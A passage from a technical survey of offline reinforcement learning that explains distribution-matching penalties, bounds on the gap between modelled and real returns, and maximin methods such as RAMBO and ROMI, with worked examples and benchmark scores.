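The program generates an action F(s, z) by starting at z and following v for ten short steps. Different values of the noise z can lead to different clusters of actions, so the model can represent both drivers who pass an obstacle on the left and drivers who pass it on the right.

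Training the flow itself to maximise Q̂ would require differentiating through all ten steps, which is expensive and often unstable. Flow Q-Learning therefore keeps the flow as a pure imitation and trains a separate policy μ(s, z) that turns the same noise into an action in one step. This policy minimises

E[−Q̂(s, μ(s, z)) + α‖μ(s, z) − F(s, z)‖²]

The second term is called a distillation loss, because one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

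Its link to the Wasserstein distance follows from the definition of a coupling. For random z, μ(s, z) has the learned policy's distribution and F(s, z) has the flow model's distribution. Because both use the same z, the pair (μ(s, z), F(s, z)) is a coupling of the two, and its average squared distance can't be below W₂²:

W₂²(μ, F) ≤ E‖μ(s, z) − F(s, z)‖²

The loss can be much larger than the distance. Suppose the flow steers right (+1) for positive noise and left (−1) for negative noise, and the policy does the opposite. The two distributions are identical, so W₂ is 0, but the two actions for each noise sample are 2 units apart, so the loss is 4. For a pessimistic method, overestimating the distance is safer than underestimating it, which is what an imperfect dual network does. However, the bound covers only the distance to the flow model. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the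 true behaviour policy can be larger by up to the flow model's error.

Park and colleagues tested the method on 73 tasks, most of them from OGBench, a newer benchmark of robot locomotion and manipulation that is generally harder than D4RL. On OGBench's 50 tasks without camera images, Flow Q-Learning succeeded in 43.8 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 31.0 per cent for ReBRAC. A version that differed only in training the flow directly through all its steps succeeded in 28.6 per cent. Flow Q-Learning did worse than ReBRAC in the largest maze (9 per cent against 26) and on D4RL's robotic-hand tasks (52 against 59). The results support using a separate one-step policy, but they don't isolate the effect of the Wasserstein penalty, because ReBRAC also differs in using a simpler kind of policy.

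### Checking the flow at a single point

Flow Q-Learning still has to run the flow for ten steps each time it computes the penalty. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, replace this with one evaluation. Their method, FAN, draws a straight line from the noise z to the policy's action μ(s, z), picks a random point on it, and compares the line's direction with the flow's velocity there:

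B = E‖(μ(s, z) − z) − v(s, t, y(t))‖², with y(t) = (1 − t)z + tμ(s, z)

If v has Lipschitz constant L in the action, this loss also bounds the distance. Let h(t) be the distance at time t between the straight line and the flow's own path from the same z, and let r(t) be the mismatch in velocity at y(t). Both paths start at z, so h(0) = 0. They separate because of the mismatch, and because the flow may have a different velocity at the two positions:

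h′(t) ≤ r(t) + L × h(t)

Grönwall's inequality turns this into a bound on the final distance, h(1) ≤ e^L × ∫ r(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to 1. Squaring it, averaging over the noise and the recorded states, and applying the coupling argument gives

E[W₂²(μ, F)] ≤ e^(2L) × B

The factor is 7.4 for L = 1 and about 22,000 for L = 5. Lee and colleagues note that standard neural networks always have some finite L, but a finite L can still be large. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action a*, the exact velocity field is (a* − x)/(1 − t), whose slope grows without limit as t approaches 1. The bound is too pessimistic here because the field pulls paths together rather than apart.

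The loss also penalises some policies whose actions match the flow's perfectly. At t = 0 the exact field points from the noise towards the average recorded action, so when the recorded actions form separate clusters, the flow's paths must bend. A straight line to the same endpoint then has a positive loss.

In experiments, FAN had the best average, or came within 5 per cent of it, in seven of nine groups of tasks. On one set of puzzles it succeeded every time, while Flow Q-Learning succeeded 30 per cent of the time. It trained 5 to 14 times faster than other methods that learn a whole distribution of returns. But FAN also uses a new critic that learns such a distribution, so these results don't isolate the penalty's effect. Lee and colleagues therefore combined the new critic with Flow Q-Learning's penalty and with ReBRAC's. FAN's own penalty was best or nearly best on four of five tasks.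 This comparison still changes two things at once, because FAN penalises both the policy and the value target, whereas Flow Q-Learning penalises only the policy.

### Should the policy match the whole distribution?

A Wasserstein penalty also discourages a policy from favouring some recorded actions over others. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that this is too restrictive. Suppose the recorded torques are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the best torque is 0.8. A policy that always chooses 0.8 is at a W₁ distance of 0.82 from the data, although the data cover that action as well as any other. To incur no penalty, the policy would have to choose torques uniformly at random from the whole range.

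They propose to constrain only the support, which is the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with at least some probability ε. Their analysis bounds the eventual loss of value by

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × δ + (1 − γ)/γ × b]

where δ is a worst-case average of the error in the Bellman updates. C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data. It is 1 if only the behaviour policy is allowed, and it can be infinite if policies may go where there are no data. The term b measures how much value the constraint rules out. Lowering ε permits more policies, which raises C and reduces b.

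Their algorithm, BEAR, limits a sampled estimate of the MMD between the learned policy and the behaviour policy instead of imposing this constraint directly. Exact MMD with a suitable kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it also penalises the policy that always chooses 0.8.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence for the argument in their experiments. KL and Wasserstein penalties did about as well as MMD, and two divergences designed for support matching brought no clear benefit. BEAR itself scored lower on average on every robot than any of the four penalties in their table. They suggest that noise in the recorded behaviour adds variety to the states rather than to the actions taken in the same state, which would leave little difference between matching the support and matching the distribution. They expect the distinction to matter more in small state spaces. Each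 of their datasets is based on a single half-trained policy, so their results provide little evidence about data from several experts who act differently.

Asadulaev and colleagues designed their method for such mixtures. Instead of adding a transport distance to the objective, they treat the whole learning problem as optimal transport. The policy is the transport map from states to actions, and the cost of assigning an action to a state is −Q̂(s, a). The policy minimises this cost under the constraint

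π(a | s) ≤ w × π_b(a | s) for every action a

With w = 1, the policy must copy the data. With w = 2, it may take any action up to twice as often as the behaviour policy, so it can keep only the better half of the recorded behaviour. In the obstacle example, this is just enough for it to always steer right. As w grows without limit, only the support constraint remains.

A second network f(s, a) ≥ 0 enforces the limit. Its value rises for actions that the policy uses too often, and the policy is trained to maximise Q̂ − f. (The paper prints f with the opposite sign, but then the maximum over f would be infinite for w > 1.) Unlike BRAC's auxiliary network, f needs no Lipschitz constraint, although the training is still adversarial.

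Asadulaev and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large w, the policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy if the critic is exact. A large w is riskier when the critic is inexact, because it lets the policy concentrate on a rarely recorded action whose value the critic overestimates.

The method's best results come from combining it with ReBRAC. The total score on six antmaze datasets rose from 461.2 to 520, but the total on nine running-robot datasets barely changed, from 796.9 to 799.45. The maze scores use the best w for each task, and ReBRAC's scores in the two largest mazes had standard deviations of about 25 across runs. The combined version also keeps the squared distance to the recorded action in its cost, so these scores don't show how well the constraint works without a Wasserstein penalty.

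## How can the states a policy visits in the model be kept close to the data?

A policy penalty compares actions one state at a time, so it can't distinguish a deviation that dies out from one that builds up. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, x metres from the centre line, and each step changes x to

x′ = cx + a

where a is the steering action and c depends on the slope of the floor. The behaviour policy starts at x = 0 and always chooses a = 0, so x is 0 in every recorded state. The learned policy always chooses a = 0.1. The W₁ distance between the two policies' actions is therefore 0.1 everywhere, whatever the value of c.

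| c | Metres from the centre after 10 steps | After 50 steps | W₁ between the states visited, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.05 | 1.26 | 20.9 | 1.64 |
| 1.2 | 2.60 | 4,550 | infinite |

The last column gives the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures over states. Since the behaviour policy never leaves the centre, this distance is the learned policy's average discounted distance from the centre, 0.1γ/(1 − γc), which becomes infinite once γc reaches 1. A dynamics model fitted to this dataset can only extrapolate when predicting what happens 5 metres from the centre.

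### Three parts of the gap between real and modelled return

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the behaviour policy as a stepping stone between the learned policy's true return J(π) and its return in the model, Ĵ(π):

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ |J(π) − J(π_b)| + |J(π_b) − Ĵ(π_b)| + |Ĵ(π_b) − Ĵ(π)|

The middle term is the model error, and the outer two are policy mismatch, once in the real environment and once in the model. MOPO's telescoping lemma needs only one term, but it averages the model's error over the learned policy's own rollouts, where an offline learner can't measure it. Here the model's error matters only on the behaviour policy's data, where held-out transitions can measure it. The price is the two mismatch terms. (The paper is about online learning, where π_b is a mixture of recent policies, but the inequality holds for any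 π_b.)

To bound each term, Fan and Ramadge use an operator B that moves a state distribution ρ forward by one step:

B(ρ) = (1 − γ) × starting distribution + γ × distribution one step after ρ

A policy's occupancy measure d is the distribution that B leaves unchanged. If B shrinks every distance D by at least a factor κ < 1, then

D(ρ, d) ≤ D(ρ, B(ρ)) + D(B(ρ), B(d)) ≤ D(ρ, B(ρ)) + κD(ρ, d)

and so D(ρ, d) ≤ D(ρ, B(ρ))/(1 − κ). A comparison over one step thus limits the difference over the whole future. In the corridor, one step of the learned policy from the recorded states moves a share γ of the mass by 0.1, which is a W₁ distance of 0.09. With κ = γc, the bound is 0.09/(1 − γc), exactly the figure in the table.

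For stochastic dynamics, Fan and Ramadge measure D by total variation, for which κ is always γ. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, their result simplifies to

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ)² × (γε_m + ε_π + ε̂_π)

where ε_m is the average total variation distance between real and predicted next states on recorded pairs. The other two are average distances between the policies' actions, ε_π over the states in the data and ε̂_π over the states that the learned policy visits in the model.

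For deterministic dynamics, total variation is 1 as soon as the prediction is slightly off, so they switch to the 1-Wasserstein distance. B then shrinks distances only if γη < 1, with

η = L_s + L_a(L_μ + L_Σ√k)

Here L_s and L_a are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and the action, L_μ and L_Σ limit how fast the policy's mean and spread change with the state, and k is the number of action components. In the corridor η is simply c. If the condition holds and the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, the model-error term is at most

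γ/(1 − γ) × L_r(1 + L_μ + L_Σ√k)/(1 − γη) × ε

where ε is the average distance between predicted and real next states on the data. The program therefore never has to compute a Wasserstein distance. Fan and Ramadge wanted to avoid assuming a Lipschitz value function, but these conditions imply one, and the second factor is its constant.

If γη reaches 1, they can prove only a one-sided bound, under further conditions. It limits how far the behaviour policy's true return can be above its return in the model. The model may still overestimate the policy's return, which is the error that pessimism needs to exclude.

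### Why short rollouts help

Fan and Ramadge represent short rollouts from recorded states, such as MOPO's, by a smaller discount factor β inside the model, which gives them an effective length of 1/(1 − β). After rescaling the shorter return, the bound becomes

r_max × [ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (βε_m + ε̂_π)/((1 − γ)(1 − β)) + β/(γ − β)]

The next table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99, β = 0.9, r_max = 1 and an average distance of 0.01 in all three places.

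| Source of error | Full-length rollouts | Short rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 99 | 9 |
| Policy mismatch in the model | 100 | 10 |
| Policy mismatch in the real environment | 100 | 100 |
| Starting from recorded states | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 299 | 129 |

No return can exceed 100 here, so neither total is a useful guarantee, but the model-error term falls by a factor of 11. Short rollouts also relax the condition for deterministic dynamics to βη < 1, which allows η up to 1.11 instead of 1.01. Reducing β further would make the policy short-sighted. For example, at β = 0, a robot whose reward is its speed minus the squared torque learns to apply no torque.

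Short rollouts do not reduce the difference in return caused by policy mismatch in the real environment. That difference is at most ε_π × r_max/(1 − γ)² when bounded by the distance between actions, but at most TV(d_π, d_b) × r_max/(1 − γ) when bounded by the distance between occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, a distance of 0.01 between actions allows a difference of 100, while the same distance between occupancy measures allows a difference of 1. Fan and Ramadge make this comparison for imitation learning, but it is also the best argument for penalising the distance between occupancy measures directly.

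### Penalising where the policy goes

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization with Distribution Correcting Regularization*, introduced DROP, which adjusts the predicted rewards by a density ratio,

w(s, a) = d̂_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a)

where d̂_π is the learned policy's occupancy measure in the model and d_D is the distribution of the data. A pair that is four times as common in rollouts as in the dataset has w = 4. They prefer this to penalties on the model's uncertainty, which need not match its actual error.

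Neither density has a formula, so DROP estimates the ratio with a family of techniques called DICE. In the basic version, the program trains a function ν(s, a) to minimise

½E_D[x(s, a)²] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀, a₀)], with x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]

For rollouts in a model, s′ comes from the model and a′ from the policy. Discounted sums telescope, so the second term equals the average of x under d̂_π. The objective is then ½E_D[x²] − E_d̂[x], and the x that minimises it at each pair is the ratio w. Solving the program gives this ratio without fitting either density. Shen and colleagues report results comparable to or better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

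Like KL, the ratio does not take distance into account. In the corridor, it is infinite both 1 millimetre and 5 metres from the centre, though a neural network's estimate of it would smooth this out.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the distance into the policy's objective instead of the reward:

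maximise λE[Q̂(s, a)] − D(d_b, d_π), with s from the dataset and a from π

They use the undiscounted occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends at each pair in the long run. D is an integral probability metric in their theory. Since d_π in the real environment is unknown, they go through the model by the triangle inequality and arrive at a bound with three parts:

- the largest change in the average of a test function when recorded pairs (s, a) are replaced by pairs (s′, a′) one step later, with s′ from the model and a′ from π;
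- the largest such change when only the recorded actions are replaced by the policy's actions in the same states;
- the model's error on the recorded data, which ordinary model training reduces.

One step is enough for the same reason as in Fan and Ramadge's argument. Another step of the policy doesn't change its long-run distribution, so if a step changes the distribution of the data, the data differ from that long-run distribution.

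In the implementation, a discriminator network learns to distinguish recorded state-action pairs from the policy's, both in the starting state and one step later, and the policy learns to fool it. This approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an f-divergence that stays finite when two distributions don't overlap. Yang and colleagues also tried the dual form of W₁, with an auxiliary network like BRAC's. The table shows normalised scores averaged over three seeds. The Wasserstein column uses the best of three settings for the gradient penalty.

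| Dataset | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 41.7 | 49.3 | 56.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 66.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 104.5 | 25.5 | 32.9 |
| Large maze | 207.7 | 26.2 | −1.4 |
| Average of 16 | 75.2 | 39.3 | 22.8 |

The penalty clearly helps on most of these tasks, though results on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data were better without it. The lower scores in the Wasserstein column are harder to attribute to the distance itself, because Yang and colleagues kept every other setting, including λ, at the value used for the Jensen–Shannon version. The two distances are on different scales, so the same λ gives a different strength of penalty. Yang and colleagues suspect that better tuning would help.

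### Separating the model's error from the policy's shift

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, compare probabilities of whole trajectories. If π_b chooses the actions and the model supplies the next states, a trajectory's probability differs from its probability under π in the real environment by the factor

∏ P̂(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a) × ∏ π_b(a | s)/π(a | s)

with both products running over the steps. They call the product of next-state ratios model bias and the product of action ratios policy shift. Taking logarithms gives a correction at each step, which they add to the logarithm of the reward (rewards must be positive):

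r̃ = log r(s, a) + α log[P(s′ | s, a)/P̂(s′ | s, a)] + β log[π(a | s)/π_b(a | s)]

Here α and β are adjustable weights. On rollouts, the α term averages −α × KL(P̂‖P), so it acts as an uncertainty penalty. The method applies the β term to recorded data. Luo and colleagues describe this term as a bonus of β × KL(π‖π_b) for leaving the behaviour policy, and they justify it by their finding that training on another policy's data hinders learning.

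Their theorem doesn't justify that bonus. It shows that a version of r̃ with fixed weights gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the return if the actions come from π_b, the policy that collected the data. Averaged over those actions, the β term is −β × KL(π_b‖π), which is a penalty. It becomes a bonus only when they draw the actions from π, a case the bound doesn't cover.

Two classifiers estimate the ratios. One distinguishes recorded transitions from modelled ones, and the other distinguishes the learned policy's actions from recorded ones. If a classifier gives probability C to the first of its two classes, the estimated log-ratio is log(C/(1 − C)), which is −1.39 for C = 0.2. Luo and colleagues report scores better than or comparable to those of earlier methods.

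A later method from largely the same researchers, DAMO, goes back to discouraging departures from the data. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, compare three distributions over transitions: the data (d_b), the policy's rollouts in the model (d̂_π), and what the policy would do in the real environment (d_π). They maximise

E[r − α log(d̂_π/d_b)] − α × D_f(d_π‖d̂_π), with transitions from d_π

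The logarithm keeps rollouts close to the data, and the f-divergence D_f keeps real behaviour close to the rollouts. Together they make the objective lower than the expected reward by at least α × KL(d_π‖d_b). The objective is therefore a lower bound on the expected reward, which by itself guarantees little. The difficulty is estimating the objective without access to d_π.

Zhou and colleagues use convex duality to rewrite it as a minimax problem, in which the critic minimises the same objective that the policy maximises. The averages in the new form need only starting states and rollouts, while a classifier estimates log(d̂_π/d_b). Information about the real dynamics therefore comes only from the classifier and the fitted model at this stage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate classifier can destabilise training and invalidate the bound.

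DAMO's reported average on 12 D4RL datasets is 74.4, compared with 72.2 for MOBILE, although the individual scores in the paper average 74.1 and 73.2. The lead comes from a single dataset, Hopper's medium-replay data, where DAMO scored 99.9 and MOBILE 57.7. MOBILE averages 74.6 over the other eleven datasets, and DAMO averages 71.8. On Walker2d's random data, DAMO scored 0.0 and MOBILE 21.6.

The ablations are more informative. On Hopper's medium-expert data, removing the logarithmic term led to overestimated values and poor scores. Removing the f-divergence did less damage, but performance declined late in training, and the states visited in the real environment drifted away from those visited in the model.

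### Choosing the data instead of the penalty

Keeping the states a policy visits close to the data is easier when the dataset already resembles good behaviour. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantify this in *Unsupervised Data Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, starting from MOPO's theorem that the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most twice the penalty along the optimal policy's rollouts.

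They assume deterministic dynamics with Lipschitz constant L_T, value functions with Lipschitz constant L_V, and a model that looks up the nearest recorded pair and returns its next state. The model's error is then at most L_T times the distance to that pair, and the average of this distance can't exceed the W₁ distance between the rollouts and the data. With another use of the triangle inequality,

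J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − C × [W₁(d*, d̂*) + W₁(d_b, d*)], where C = 2γL_V L_T/(1 − γ)

Here π̂ is the policy MOPO learns, π* is the optimal policy, and d* and d̂* are the optimal policy's occupancy measures in the real environment and in the model. The distance between d* and d̂* is unknown, so He and colleagues suggest treating it as about equal to W₁(d_b, d*), which gives an approximate upper bound on the loss of 2C × W₁(d_b, d*). For γ = 0.9, L_V = 2 and L_T = 1, the bound is 7.2 when W₁(d_b, d*) is 0.1. The bound they prove also adds the diameters of the recorded region and the action space, so it stays above zero even if the optimal policy collected the data.

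W₁ also makes mixed datasets look worse than they are. If a tenth of the data comes from the optimal policy and the rest lies 10 units away, W₁ is 9. But every pair the optimal policy visits has a recorded neighbour at distance 0, and the model's error depends only on that neighbour. He and colleagues partly correct for this with a tighter bound for mixtures, which replaces one of the two distances with the distance to the closest contributing policy.

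Their application is collecting data before the task is known. They train ten policies online and reward each for its W₁ distance from the nearest of the others, so that at least one is likely to be near the optimal policy for the eventual task. Once the task is known, they recompute the rewards, pick the policy whose data has the highest average return, and run MOPO on that data alone. In a test with a four-legged robot, this produced policies for all six directions of travel they tried.

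### Staying near a base policy

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove a guarantee for policies that change only a little at a time. Their setting is online, so the agent collects fresh data with its current policy before each update, and every episode eventually ends. The model predicts in a learned, compressed representation of the state.

They limit the ratio π(a | s)/π_b(a | s), where π_b is now the current policy. Let D be its largest value over all states and actions. If D < 1/γ, and the model's rewards and transitions are sufficiently smooth,

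|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ N × (ℓ_R/γ + Kℓ_P)/(1/D − γ)

N is the average episode length under π_b, and K is a Lipschitz constant for values in the model. ℓ_R is the reward error and ℓ_P is the W₁ distance between real and predicted next states. Both are averaged over what π_b visits, so the agent can measure them.

D must be below 1/γ because the new policy can make a t-step trajectory at most Dᵗ times as likely, and discounting by γᵗ outweighs this only if γD < 1. For γ = 0.99, D must stay below 1.0101, so if π_b takes an action half the time, the new policy can take it at most about 50.5 per cent of the time. Even at D = 1.009, the factor 1/(1/D − γ) is about 930, compared with 100 when the policy is unchanged (D = 1).

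By a second theorem, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus a similar error term. An online agent can take many such steps and measure the model's error again after each one, but an offline learner gets no new data and has to keep its final policy within the limit of the original behaviour policy. Like a KL penalty, the limit rules out any action that π_b never takes.

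The practical algorithm removes the incentive to exceed a limit on the ratio but doesn't strictly enforce that limit. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it outperformed both PPO and PPO with a similar model-learning objective. But the algorithm uses the model to shape the representation and trains the policy on real experience. When Delgrange and colleagues trained the policy on imagined trajectories instead, it learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of both baselines.

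## What if the policy is trained against the worst model near the learned one?

An uncertainty penalty requires an estimate of the model error at every state-action pair, and neural networks often estimate it badly. A maximin method needs no such estimate. It considers every dynamics model that fits the recorded transitions about as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models.

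### The maximin problem

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, assume a class M of candidate models that contains the true dynamics P. They fit the most likely candidate, P̂, and form the uncertainty set

U = {P′ in M : E_D[TV(P̂(· | s, a), P′(· | s, a))²] ≤ ε}

where the average runs over the recorded pairs. Let J(π, P′) be the return of π under the dynamics P′. The problem is then to

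choose π to maximise min J(π, P′), the minimum running over all P′ in U

MOPO lowers the rewards and keeps the fitted dynamics, while this method keeps the rewards and changes the dynamics.

Write L(π) for the minimum. If the true dynamics are in U, L(π) never exceeds the true return J(π). The usual argument for pessimism then applies to the chosen policy π̂ and any comparison policy π*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

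The loss is at most the amount by which the worst model underrates π*. It doesn't matter how badly the models misjudge other policies.

The limit ε applies only to the average error over the dataset. With ε = 0.001, a model in U can be completely wrong about an action that makes up a thousandth of the data. Only the class M limits what a model can predict for state-action pairs outside the data. If M allows any outcome for the unrecorded right turn at the junction, then under the worst model the turn takes the robot to the worst possible state. The effect is similar to that of MOReL's hard stop.

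### Covering one policy instead of all

How far L(π*) can fall below J(π*) depends on coverage. Uehara and Sun measure it by

C(π*) = max E_d*[TV(P′, P)²] / E_ρ[TV(P′, P)²], the maximum running over all P′ in M

where d* is the occupancy measure of π* in the real environment and ρ is the distribution that produced the data. C(π*) is the most by which a model's squared error where π* goes can exceed its squared error on the data. It is never larger than the greatest ratio d*(s, a)/ρ(s, a). With n recorded transitions and rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

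J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c/(1 − γ)² × √(C(π*) × log(|M|/δ)/n)

for every policy π*, where c is an unspecified constant.

If the junction is the whole problem, the data consist of 400 left turns, 100 drives straight on and no right turns. The density ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a policy that always turns left, 1/0.2 = 5 for one that always drives straight on, and infinite for one that always turns right. The theorem therefore guarantees a result close to that of the left-turning policy. The bound is twice as large for the straight policy, and there is no guarantee for the right-turning one, which does no harm here because turning left is best.

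A theorem that requires coverage of all policies would not apply to this dataset, because one possible policy turns right. Jiang and Xie call the two conditions all-policy and single-policy coverage. Uehara and Sun point out that earlier guarantees for fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning values from a dataset, needed all-policy coverage. This is a demanding requirement, because finding a behaviour policy that explores everything is itself a hard problem.

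C(π*) can also be finite where the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the candidate models differ only in the floor's friction, which is the same everywhere. A model with the wrong friction then mispredicts the recorded left turns too, so the data can rule it out even if they contain no right turns.

Covering state-action pairs is also much easier than covering whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions, where the behaviour policy picks one at random. For a policy that always takes the first action, the state-action ratio is 2. Importance sampling reweights whole recorded trajectories, so its ratio can reach 2^H over H steps, or about 10¹⁵ for H = 50.

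For γ = 0.99, C(π*) = 5, 1,000 candidate models, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the theorem's bound falls below the largest possible return, 100, at about 495,000 transitions. D4RL's larger datasets have a million, but a class of neural networks is far richer than 1,000 candidates. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that assuming the true dynamics are in M is usually considered stronger than the corresponding assumption about value functions. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the worst model in U when the models are neural networks.

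### When a worst case equals a penalty

The inner minimum is easier to understand one transition at a time. A robust decision process has an uncertainty set for the next-state distribution at each state and action. If this set is a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the prediction, the quantity to compute is

min E[V(s′)] with s′ from P′, the minimum running over all P′ with W₁(P′, P̂) ≤ ε

Suppose the value function is linear, V(s) = w · s + b. Its Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖, so by the dual form of W₁ the average value can't fall by more than ε‖w‖. Shifting every predicted state by ε in the direction in which V falls fastest achieves exactly that, provided the shifted states exist. The worst case is therefore

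E[V(s′)] − ε‖w‖, with s′ from P̂

The worst-case loss is the radius times the slope of the value function. On path B of the corridor example, that is 0.54 after discounting, the same as MOPO's theoretical penalty. If the value function isn't linear, the radius times its Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit on the loss, and the loss may be smaller where the function is flat.

The exact answer for a general value function comes from a dual formula, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MICRO*, take from earlier work on robust optimisation. For W₁ it is

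sup { E[min (V(x) + p‖x − s′‖)] − pε }, with s′ from P̂

where the inner minimum runs over all states x and the supremum over all p ≥ 0. The multiplier p acts as a price per metre. An opponent may move each predicted state s′ to any other state x, but pays p for every metre. At a low price the opponent moves a lot of probability a long way, and at a high price none. The supremum finds the price at which the average move just uses up the budget of ε metres.

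In the linear case, the adversary gains by moving states without limit if the penalty per unit of distance is below ‖w‖, and gains nothing by moving them if it is above ‖w‖. The best penalty is therefore ‖w‖, which again gives a loss of ε‖w‖.

The result is different beside a ditch. Suppose the model predicts with certainty that the robot stops at 0, the ditch begins 1 metre away, and ε = 0.1. The value is 1 before the ditch and 0 from its edge onward. The opponent can leave the robot at 0, which gives 1, or move it to the edge, which gives 0 plus a penalty p. The formula becomes the supremum of min(1, p) − 0.1p, which is 0.9 at p = 1. The worst distribution puts 10 per cent of the probability at the edge of the ditch and leaves the rest at 0, so the average move is 0.1 metres.

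### Training the model as an opponent

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned the maximin problem into a practical algorithm. It alternates between updating the policy to raise its return in the model and updating the model to lower that return while still predicting the recorded transitions. The objective is

max over π, min over P′: λJ(π, P′) − E_D[log P′(s′ | s, a)]

A larger λ makes the method more pessimistic. To lower the return, the algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

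∇J = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) × ∇ log P′(s′, r | s, a)], averaged over rollouts in the model up to a constant factor

This is the policy gradient, a standard way to train policies, with the model in the policy's place. The model receives a state and an action and samples a next state and a reward. Suppose it gives equal probability to two outcomes of a right turn, open road worth 10 and a ditch worth 2, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. Then Q is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The bracket is 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 for the road and 1.8 − 5.4 = −3.6 for the ditch, so a step down the gradient makes the road less likely and the ditch more likely. For a left turn, the log-likelihood term would counteract the same step because of the 400 recordings.

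The theory says training should adjust the multiplier λ until the model is just inside the uncertainty set, but RAMBO fixes λ by hand. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that RAMBO's value is only 0.0003. They reran RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with λ set to 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. The three smallest values gave almost the same scores and Q-values. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the Q-values diverged to very large negative numbers at 0.05 and 0.1. The gradients exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

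A likely cause is that the log-likelihood term applies only to recorded pairs. For other pairs, nothing stops the model from predicting ever worse outcomes. The critic learns lower values from these predictions, and the next model update starts from those lower values.

If 0.0003 is hardly different from 0, the opponent contributes little to RAMBO's scores. But Rigter and colleagues report from their own ablations that adversarial training is crucial to its performance. The two groups used different code, which may explain the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues also tested nothing between 0.005 and 0.05, so a useful setting may be in that range.

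### A target value instead of an opponent

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, gives the model a definite value to aim for. For each recorded transition, it draws ten random states s̃ᵢ within a distance ξ of the recorded next state s′ and takes the lowest value among them. The loss is

E_D[(E[V̂(ŝ)] − min V̂(s̃ᵢ))²], with ŝ from the model

Squaring the difference also penalises predicting a state whose value is below the target, which removes RAMBO's incentive to keep lowering values indefinitely. If the robot stopped 5 centimetres from a ditch, a radius of 10 centimetres can set the target to the ditch's value, while a radius of 1 centimetre keeps it at the road's value.

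Ten samples cover only part of the ball in a high-dimensional state space. If the value function is linear and the samples are drawn uniformly in HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions, the lowest of ten sampled values is on average only about a third of the way from the value at the ball's center to its minimum, so the effective radius is closer to ξ/3 than ξ. Using 20 or 30 samples hardly changed ROMI's average score.

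The loss has another weakness, which is that any next state with the right value satisfies it, however unrealistic. ROMI therefore trains the model at two levels:

1. At the inner level, the model takes a gradient step to make the recorded transitions more likely, with each transition multiplied by a weight between 0.5 and 2.
2. At the outer level, a second network, which sets these weights, takes a gradient step to reduce the loss above for the updated model.

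A transition gets more weight if training on it moves the model's predicted values towards the pessimistic targets. When Qiao and colleagues trained the model on the loss alone, its prediction errors grew and scores fell on both datasets they tried.

This design also limits how pessimistic the model can become. In a deterministic environment, a network flexible enough to fit every recorded transition would make the same predictions whatever the weights. The weights matter only because real networks fit imperfectly. They did have an effect on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where Q-values fell steadily as ξ rose from 0.01 to 10 and training never collapsed.

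The total normalised scores in the table all come from Qiao and colleagues' experiments with a million training steps. IQL and CQL are model-free, and CQL lowers the critic's values for unrecorded actions.

| Method | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| ROMI | 953.5 | 472.2 |
| Count-MORL | 927.5 | not tested |
| MOBILE | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| RAMBO | 804.1 | 382.8 |
| MOPO | 769.6 | 258.1 |
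| IQL | 710.2 | 461.2 |
| CQL | 709.1 | 466.3 |

(MOPO averages 64.1 per D4RL dataset here, compared with 36.7 in its original paper, which used an earlier version of the datasets and different code.)

ROMI improves convincingly on RAMBO. It matched RAMBO on one D4RL dataset and beat it on the other 11 and on all nine NeoRL datasets. The largest gain was on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where the score rose from 73.7 to 113.3.

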